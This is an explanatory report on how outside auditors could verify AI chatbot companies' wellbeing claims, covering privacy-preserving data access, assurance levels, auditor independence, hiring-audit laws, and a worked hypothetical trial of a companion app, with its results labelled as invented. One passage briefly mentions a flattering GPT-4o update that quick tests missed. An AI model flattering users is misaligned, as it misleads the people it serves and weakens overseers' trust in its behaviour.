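People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, so a company has a good reason not to send those conversations to an auditor. Several technical methods let auditors learn from private data without taking a copy, but each one also hides some information from them.

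In a **secure room**, physical or virtual, the auditor can study the data but can't remove it. This makes it hard to combine the data with the auditor's own survey, and whoever runs the room may be able to see what the auditor is looking for. The Commission's rules allow a third party to run the room, which would at least stop the company from watching. Democracy Reporting International (2025) complained that TikTok's secure room significantly limits the scope and quality of research.

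An auditor can also **send code to the data**. The company runs the auditor's program on its own servers and returns only the totals. The auditor never sees the individual records, so they might not notice if someone had deleted the records of users who dropped out. Comparing the number of records with the number of accounts in the billing system would help detect this.

In **aggregated conversation analysis**, an AI model reads the conversations, sorts them into groups, and shows people only the groups and their sizes. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations in a similar way. Leaving out any group with fewer than, say, 50 users protects those users' privacy but could hide a rare and serious harm. This method can also miss a decline in wellbeing that is visible only across months of one person's chats. If the model misreads sarcasm or slang, nobody sees the original conversation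 to correct the mistake. An auditor can estimate the error rate by secretly adding invented conversations whose correct classification is known.

**Differential privacy** gives a mathematical guarantee. The company adds random noise to each published result so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data was included. For any possible result:

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

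Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. A parameter, ε, sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most about 10%. For a count in which each person appears at most once, a standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε, which is 14 people at ε = 0.1. This noise would make no practical difference to a count of 76,000 ChatGPT users who showed signs of delusion, but if a small companion app had eight such users, its published count could easily be 20 or −5.

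The privacy guarantee also weakens with every question. After 50 questions at ε = 0.1, the total ε can reach 5, which means that including one person's data could change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. The company therefore has to limit how much the auditor can ask.

Finally, the auditor can ask users for **consent** to read their conversations in full, but people with the most sensitive conversations may refuse more often. Suppose 1% of users have had a severely harmful conversation. If 10% of them agree to share, compared with 30% of everyone else, the auditor will find a rate of only 0.34%. Users also can't consent on behalf of the friends and relatives they write about.

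Combining methods avoids some of these problems. For example, the company could run the auditor's classifier on everyone's conversations and return separate rates for people who consented and people who refused. If the rates are similar, the auditor can be more confident that the conversations they can read are typical.

### From black boxes to assurance levels

AI researchers have also debated access, though mostly about models rather than users. In 2024, outside testers typically had "black-box" access, meaning that they could send a model messages and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to examine a model's inner workings and see information such as how the developer trained and tested it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the necessary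 minimum, partly because it is less risky than deeper access and shows how the actual system behaves.

A company's internal test results and its experiments on users are more useful for auditing wellbeing claims than the inside of its model. Looking inside the model would add little, because an auditor could understand every number in a chatbot's network without knowing whether its users still see their friends.

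By 2026 the discussion had moved on to how much confidence different amounts of access can justify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies with the most advanced models:

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Testing interface; some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
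| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Deeper system access; internal records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions; constant monitoring | Several million a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections | Several million a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

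They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. The cost figures are very rough estimates.

AAL-2 would already prevent some of the ways a company could mislead someone auditing its chatbot. Auditors at that level check that the model they tested is the one the public uses, and they repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the company picked the favourable ones. The proposal also covers self-harm and emotional dependence on AI.

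The AAL framework is designed for claims about safety and security. None of its four levels includes asking users how their lives are going, so a company could pass an AAL-4 audit and still have no evidence that anyone is less lonely. For about $500,000, roughly the price of an AAL-1 audit, researchers could pay 12,600 people $40 each to take part in a trial, which would provide much more evidence about a claim about wellbeing.

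### Secrecy and security

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or become targets for hackers. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another. These risks are real, especially when an auditor has access to a model's weights, the numbers someone could use to copy it.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" reads confidential files but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI companies could have auditors work on site or on monitored laptops, give each auditor only part of the picture, and make them liable for leaks. Some newer protections are less proven. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but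 only on small models that weren't in public use.

Secrecy is also a weaker objection to wellbeing audits than to security audits, because a wellbeing auditor doesn't need the model weights. Results of product experiments can reveal a company's plans, but the auditor could agree to delay publishing those details.

Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise companies would benefit from withholding the worst evidence. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, says a lack of public data delayed action on social media and recommends laws to close the information gap for chatbots.

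The hardest objection to answer is that giving auditors access to internal research could discourage companies from doing it. Meta's study of people leaving Facebook is now evidence against the company in court, and a cautious lawyer might advise a chatbot company never to measure loneliness. An auditor can refuse to confirm any outcome claim that has no study behind it, so a company that wants to advertise a benefit has to test for it. But a company that makes no such claim can still avoid studying how its product affects users.

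## Can an auditor paid by the company be independent?

An auditor with full access to a company's data can still write a misleading report. The company wants a favourable result, and it usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. (Most ESG raters, by contrast, get their income mainly from investors.) An auditor who reports that a companion chatbot makes people lonelier may lose that client and put off others. This can bias a report even if the auditor doesn't lie, because every audit involves judgement calls, such as whether a 40% dropout rate is serious enough to mention.

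*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites research showing that financial auditors do worse work when their clients seem willing to buy other services from them later. It also criticises an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring software company, because Pymetrics helped decide which questions the auditors would ask. A chatbot company with the same influence could steer its auditor towards measuring users' mood after a chat rather than how often they see their friends.

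### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees ($800) to do properly, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

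The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges measured 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which plants would get one.
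4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits. When the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same plants, only 56% of readings were within the limits, so auditors were hiding about two thirds of the violations. They often reported a figure just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass looks more believable.

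The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. Some of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit but often threatened to close the very dirty ones or cut off their electricity, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

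Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change separately. They also warn that over a longer period the plants might have started colluding with the auditors.

### Which parts could work for chatbots?

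| Gujarat's rule | Version for a wellbeing audit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An app store or a group of universities draws the auditor from an approved list | Few qualified auditors; a new one needs time to learn the product |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Companies pay into a fund, which pays the auditor whatever the result | A few large companies might provide most of the money |
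| Back-checks | A second team repeats some test conversations and surveys some users again | Users may not want to answer twice |
| Pay for accuracy | The auditor gets a bonus for matching the second team | Careful teams may disagree |

Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. Suppose an auditor reports users' average WHO-5 wellbeing score, and a second team surveys 200 of the same users a week later. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8 and the standard deviation is 23 points, the two averages for those users will usually differ by no more than 2 points by chance. The second team would catch an auditor who had inflated the average by 5 points, but not by 1.

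Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. The Gujarat auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that somebody had made a mistake or cheated. Jafari and colleagues found much less agreement among psychiatrists grading a chatbot's answers to suicidal users. A bonus for matching a second psychiatrist would partly reward auditors for guessing that psychiatrist's opinions. Paying for accuracy would make more sense for facts such as how many users dropped out or whether an alert arrived.

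Random assignment also depends on the audit being compulsory. A Gujarat plant that skipped its audit risked closure. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report in a given year, some because they had closed or said they were exempt. A chatbot company that was assigned a strict auditor could cancel a voluntary audit. An app store could prevent this by removing the wellbeing claim from the listing of any company that cancels.

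### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to arrange audits of some of the AI tools they use to screen job applicants. They must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on their website. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio.

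Few audits appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking and had found 116 by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants.

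One reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the tool has a large enough influence on the decision, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions for *Null Compliance*, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If an employer has posted nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or uses no tool that the law covers.

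Another reason is that a bad audit can help somebody sue. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might advise keeping the audit private. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet in the published audits *Null Compliance* examined, only nine of 386 ratios were that low.

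Someone who read only the published audits would therefore think hiring tools were fairer than they probably are. The same would happen with chatbots if companies could read their wellbeing audits before deciding whether to publish them. An honest auditor can't prevent this without a contract or a law that requires publication whatever the result.

Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the published audits left out applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and that counting them could often have pushed a ratio below 0.8. This is similar to a wellness app leaving out users who quit. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

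The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

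### California's rules for AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the public registry, which the state's Government Operations Agency will run, may carry out a "covered AI audit". The statute, reproduced by CalMatters, contains these independence rules:

- An auditor can't take a covered audit if a financial, business or employment relationship with the company would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a relationship by itself.
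- An auditor can't evaluate a system or process that it materially helped to design or run.
- Nobody may work on the audit who had an important role in its subject matter as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.

An earlier version of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor could start work there within days of finishing a favourable report, provided they hadn't discussed the job during the audit.

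The law also lets anyone report a registered auditor for misconduct, and protects the auditor's staff who do so. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's independence rules instead.

These rules would stop some obvious conflicts, but they leave the company free to choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and hire someone else next time. They include none of the four changes that Duflo and colleagues tested. They resemble Gujarat's old system, which also required auditors to be qualified and certified, and could revoke their certification. California's auditors may still behave better, since a well-known firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits, especially in a market with few firms, but note that in the United States it hasn't reliably been enough without oversight by regulators.

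SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, creates a voluntary system in which "independent verification organisations" assess AI systems and models. These organisations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Working groups will also help identify safety standards.

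Illinois goes further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires major developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). That would make a bad result harder to hide than it is in New York, but the audit covers compliance with a safety law, not users' wellbeing.

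### Would a wellbeing audit be covered?

Both California laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law. The audits of children's chatbots under Adam's Law fit this definition closely. A study of whether Replika's users become less lonely does not fit it, because the study examines the users and no state law requires Replika to make them less lonely.

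California's ban on false advertising may give auditors one way to include wellbeing claims in an audit. An auditor could examine how a company checks its advertisements before publishing them, and argue that these checks are controls needed for legal compliance. But the audit would cover only the checking procedure. The auditor could find that two lawyers and a psychologist had approved the claim "makes people more social" without finding out whether it was true.

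An earlier version of SB 813 came closer to covering outcomes. According to a California Assembly analysis, covered audits would have included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", and the verification organisations would have needed expertise in judging whether AI systems "achieve demonstrable outcomes" that promote safety and efficacy, among other things. A standard for efficacy might eventually have included wellbeing.

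As the laws stand, anybody will be able to sell an audit of a wellbeing claim in California without registering, even after 2029. A registered auditor could sell one too, and AB 1405's specific conflict-of-interest bans wouldn't apply to that audit. Customers might see the auditor on a state registry and assume the state's rules covered the work. The registry must carry a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but few people who see an "independently audited" badge in an app store will read it.

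### Who supports the laws, and who gets the blame?

OpenAI supported both California laws, although it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments nationally, according to CIO Dive. Supporting them committed it to little, since SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 mostly regulates auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both. It argued that California was setting up its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). This concern is reasonable for audits of security or crisis procedures, where several states may want slightly different documents, but it matters less for wellbeing claims, which none of these standards yet covers.

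Critics of audits worry, as Public Citizen did about FDA authorisation, that a favourable result could shield a company from blame. Gerchick and colleagues mention concerns about "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a harmful system look trustworthy. If a family sued a chatbot company over a suicide, the company could cite an auditor's finding that its crisis procedures met recognised standards. If the audit was thorough, that would be fair evidence that the company had taken care. But a lenient auditor could have reached the same finding, and even if the procedures were good, the finding wouldn't show what the chatbot said to that user.

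New York's experience suggests that companies will publish audits that protect them and withhold those that could be used against them. Courts and regulators could reduce the advantage of doing this by giving little weight to an audit unless someone other than the company chose the auditor and the company agreed beforehand to publish the result.

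## How would an audit of one claim run from start to finish?

Suppose a company sells Wren, a companion chatbot, with the claim "Our companion reduces loneliness." Wren and its results are invented, but the scales, typical effect sizes and most of the difficulties come from real trials.

The company's only evidence is a survey in which new users became much less lonely over eight weeks. *A Digital App-Based Intervention (Platoniq) to Reduce Loneliness* reports a similar result for a real app, whose users improved by 0.71 standard deviations. But the study had no control group, and the researchers call for randomised trials. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* describes a trial of 57 students in which those on the waiting list also became less lonely, and neither treatment did better than waiting. Wren's auditor therefore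 can't confirm the claim from the survey and has to run a trial.

### Rewriting the claim

The auditor and the company first agree on a version of the claim that could turn out false:

| Question | Answer for Wren |
|---|---|
| Which users? | People over 60 who live alone and want to try a companion app |
| Which scale? | The 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, scored from 20 to 80 |
| Compared with what? | A word-game app |
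| After how long? | Six months |
| By how much? | At least 2 points, on average |

No loneliness scale is clearly the best. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (Alma Economics, 2025), a study for the UK government, found 50 evaluations that tracked people's loneliness. Most used one of three scales, including the UCLA scale and its three-item version, but no research had compared how well they detect change. Charities and researchers thought longer scales were better at detecting change but more tiring to fill in. The study also recommends trying the questions on a few participants first. Wren's auditor could do this to find out whether people count the chatbot when a question asks about companionship.

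The comparison activity has to suit the claim. Word games take up the same time as Wren without offering company. Texting another person would be a harder test, because it was the only activity that reduced loneliness in the student trial that UBC News reported.

The time frame matters because relief can be brief. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness was about a fifth lower just after a chat than just before it. It also fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily check-ins caring. Wren's auditor should therefore survey both groups equally often, and not straight after a chat.

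The 2-point minimum comes from earlier trials. Lim, Hennessey and colleagues (2024), in *The KIND Challenge community intervention to reduce loneliness and social isolation*, randomly assigned 4,284 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, either to do at least one act of kindness a week for four weeks or to wait. Scores on the 20-item scale had a standard deviation of about 12 points. The trial's protocol, *A randomised controlled trial of the Nextdoor Kind Challenge*, treats an effect of 0.14 standard deviations (1.7 points) as large enough to be useful, and cites an average of about 0.2 (2.4 points) in earlier loneliness trials.

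A much larger effect is possible. *Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* reports that ten weeks of online therapy reduced loneliness by 0.57 standard deviations more than a waiting list did. But an average effect of 2 points would be hard to detect in any one person. A later analysis of the same trial, *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, counts a person's improvement as reliable only if it is at least 2.7 points on a nine-item scale. That is a tenth of the scale's range, equivalent to 6 points on the 20-item version. If Wren passes, the company will still have to keep the words "on average" in its claim.

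### Fixing the plan

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which governs audits of the largest online platforms, requires auditors to set their criteria and their threshold for a material error before they begin, and to report any later change of method. Wren's auditor follows the same rules and publishes the plan.

The plan is to recruit 2,000 people, give half of them Wren and half the word games, and get answers from about 800 in each group after six months. The usual sample-size formula gives only about 560 per group. But Wren's estimated benefit also has to be at least 2 points, and with 560 answers per group, a decent product could easily fall short by chance. With 800 per group and an adjustment for starting scores, the estimate has a random error of about 0.43 points, so a product with a true benefit of 2.4 points would pass about four times in five.

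The plan also lists harms that would defeat the claim even if average loneliness fell. The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), suggests what to measure, since it tracked time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use as well as loneliness. Wren fails if any of these happens:

- Its users spend at least an hour a week less with other people than the word-game group does.
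- More than 5% of its users develop compulsive use that disrupts their lives.
- Independent clinicians conclude that Wren probably caused a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode.

These limits are judgement calls, and another auditor might reasonably choose stricter ones. The last test is weak, because even if none of 1,000 users had a case, the true rate could still be about 1 in 330.

Finally, the plan says how to handle people who don't give final scores. In Lim and colleagues' UK trial, only 48% of the kindness group and 59% of the waiting list gave loneliness scores at the end. The researchers' statistical analysis assumed that the data they did have could account for who was missing. Wren's auditor will also recalculate the result assuming that the missing users ended up 3 points lonelier than their records predict. If that changes the verdict, the audit is inconclusive.

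### The results

| Invented result | Wren compared with word games | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness at four weeks | 2.2 points lower | 1.4 to 3.0 lower |
| Loneliness at six months | 0.3 points lower | 1.1 lower to 0.5 higher |
| Time with other people at six months | 10 minutes a week less | 40 less to 20 more |
| Loneliness of the heaviest fifth of Wren users at six months | 2.0 points higher than the whole word-game group | 0.5 to 3.5 higher |

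A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. At six months, the range for loneliness includes zero and stops well short of 2 points, so Wren probably doesn't provide the claimed benefit. The pessimistic assumption about missing users makes the result worse. None of the three harms reached its limit.

A four-week trial would have made Wren look like a success. Lim and colleagues stopped at four weeks, and they acknowledge they don't know how long the benefit of kindness lasts.

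### The heaviest users

The alarming result in the last row of the table does not establish that heavy use of Wren made people lonelier, because the trial randomly assigned who got Wren but not how much they used it. Someone whose closest friend died in the third month might have become lonelier and talked to Wren more as a result. The heaviest Wren users may also have had fewer friends from the start than the word-game group, which includes all kinds of people.

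Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they surveyed 439 Character.AI users again after about a year. By then, 108 had stopped using the app, and lighter users were more likely to have stopped. A survey of current users would therefore include too many heavy users.

Wren's auditor can make a fairer comparison by using the starting survey to predict who in both groups would use Wren most. The auditor can then compare the likely heavy users who got Wren with those who got word games. Suppose the Wren users in this comparison are 0.8 points lonelier, with an interval from 2.7 points lonelier to 1.1 points less lonely. That result is consistent with either real harm or no harm. A new trial that randomly gave some users a daily time limit would be a better test.

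The auditor should report the result for heavy users as a warning but not base the audit opinion on it. For the same reason, the company can't leave out the heaviest fifth of users and advertise that everyone else became 0.9 points less lonely.

### Four possible opinions

Accountants have standard names for conclusions that fall short of full approval. IFAC's *Sustainability Assurance* (2024), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, lists them as qualified, adverse and disclaimer. For Wren, the four possible opinions would be:

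| Opinion | Six-month result that permits it | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Estimate of at least 2 points, interval entirely above zero, no defeating harm | "People over 60 living alone were less lonely after six months with Wren than with word games, by an average of 2.6 points." |
| Confirmed with limits (qualified) | The same, but with a gap in the evidence | "The claim is fairly stated for women. Too few men took part for us to reach a conclusion about them." |
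| Not confirmed (adverse) | Interval entirely below 2 points, or a defeating harm | "Wren did not reduce loneliness by 2 points after six months. Our estimate is 0.3 points, and a benefit above 1.1 is unlikely." |
| Unable to conclude (disclaimer) | Anything else, including a verdict that depends on the missing people | "We could not obtain enough evidence to say whether the claim is true or false." |

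The results permit only "not confirmed".

The company would presumably prefer "confirmed with limits", with the benefit limited to the first four weeks. The auditor should refuse. Under the European Commission's rules, an auditor of a large platform can conclude "positive with comments", but the comments can't concern whether the platform complied. Similarly, a limit on Wren's claim can narrow the group of users it covers, but it can't shorten the agreed six months to four weeks once the results are known.

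The company could still accurately write: "After four weeks, people with Wren were slightly less lonely than people with word games. After six months there was no clear difference." The audit contract should forbid quoting the first sentence without the second.

Nextdoor's publicity shows why the contract needs such a clause. In Nextdoor's *Global study finds knowing as few as 6 neighbors reduces the likelihood* (2020), its chief executive said the data from the kindness trial confirmed that Nextdoor "reduces loneliness and social isolation". But everyone in the trial used Nextdoor, including the people on the waiting list, so the trial could measure the effect of kindness but not of the platform. The announcement also reported that the share of participants who felt lonely had halved, a before-and-after figure, and didn't mention that the effect on loneliness in Australia wasn't significant.

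Readers may also overlook a finding of "unable to conclude." The EU rules require auditors who can't reach a conclusion to explain why. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) states near the beginning that it omits every obligation that lacked enough evidence. Someone who reads only the conclusions could miss those obligations, so Wren's auditor should list any unresolved claim next to the others.

### "You stay in control"

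Suppose the company also advertises that with Wren "you stay in control". The auditor can turn this autonomy claim into three tests, again with invented results:

- **Leaving a conversation.** The auditor says goodbye 500 times from ordinary accounts, and Wren never tries to prolong the chat.
- **Keeping to a plan.** Users state how much they intend to use Wren next month, and 30% of them use it more than twice that much.
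- **Feeling in control.** In a survey, 94% of users say they decide when to use Wren.

The first result supports a narrow claim about behaviour, "Wren lets you leave when you say goodbye", for the version and situations tested. The other two conflict, and nobody has established how large a gap between planned and actual use shows a loss of control. Some of the 30% may have liked Wren more than they expected.

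A comparison with word games wouldn't settle this. A four-week follow-up to Guingrich and Graziano's three-week Replika trial found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to a summary by De Freitas. This is decent evidence that companion chatbots aren't always addictive. But the chatbot users in the trial were assigned to it rather than choosing it, and a product can be less habit-forming than a word game and still be hard to give up.

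The auditor can confirm the claim about goodbyes but must report "unable to conclude" for the claim "you stay in control". Recruiting more people wouldn't help until there is an agreed standard for how much control is enough.

### How long would the opinion last?

Wren may change during the trial or soon after it. Many small companies rent their AI model from a larger company, which can update or withdraw it.

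In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested what happens to an audit in that situation. The study asked models from several providers how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available on the same platform. The fourth, from OpenAI, had the same name but a significantly different pattern of bias. The extra amount it invested in founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000.

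Every model still favoured elite founders in all 16 rounds of testing, so an update might change the size of an effect without changing its direction. Nobody knows whether this is also true of a chatbot's effect on loneliness, which depends on users' lives as well as the model.

Freezing the model for the trial would help, but the company may not be able to. Wren's trial needs the same model for about nine months, including recruitment, and the longest notice period Facchini found was six months. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice for a model in the study but gave only three. A model can also change while keeping its name. In July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter, and a filter could easily affect how a companion replies to a distressed user. A company that runs an openly available model on its own servers avoids most of this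 problem.

The simplest of the three main ways to deal with updates is to tie the opinion to a version. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change materially. This takes little extra work, but Wren could change materially before the auditor finished writing the opinion. The contract could allow small changes within agreed limits, as the FDA's change plans do, although Brundage and colleagues say there's no consensus yet on which changes to an AI system should trigger a new review.

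The auditor could also **re-test at every update**. Repeating the goodbye tests and a few hundred other test conversations takes days and is enough for the auditor to renew an opinion about behaviour, but renewing one about loneliness would take another six-month trial. Quick tests can also miss a problem, as OpenAI's did with the flattering GPT-4o update.

With a **standing holdout group**, the company would randomly give one in ten willing new users the word games for six months, and the auditor would survey both groups continuously. If 80% of people answered, about 5,000 eligible sign-ups every six months would give nearly the same precision as the original trial. Of the three methods, only this one keeps measuring loneliness as Wren changes, but the results would always be six months late and would combine several versions of Wren. Some held-out users would also get another chatbot. *How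 frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that continuous auditing finds problems sooner but requires spending on monitoring systems, maintenance and specialist staff.

A sensible contract for a product like Wren would suspend the auditor's opinion on loneliness whenever the underlying model changes, and end it after a year even if the model stays the same. Behavioural tests would show whether a new version had obvious faults. The company could advertise the loneliness result again only after collecting new data from a holdout group or another trial.

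### Time and cost

Lim and colleagues registered their four-week trial in May 2020 and recruited participants between July and September. Nextdoor announced the results in December, less than seven months after registration, but the journal article didn't appear until August 2024. The online therapy trial was slower. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of a Guided and Unguided Internet-Based Self-help Intervention*, recruitment began in May 2021 and the researchers expected to finish the 12-month follow-ups in 2023.

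Wren's audit would probably take about 14 months: two to agree on the claim and plan, three to recruit, six to wait, and three to analyse the results and write the opinion.

The cost is more of a guess. Paying 2,000 participants $75 each comes to $150,000. Three staff at $150,000 a year each would add about $525,000 over 14 months, bringing the total to roughly $700,000 before clinicians' fees and overheads. If Wren's underlying model changed twice a year and the auditor ran a full trial each time, the company would pay about $1.4 million a year, and each opinion would cover a version it had already replaced.
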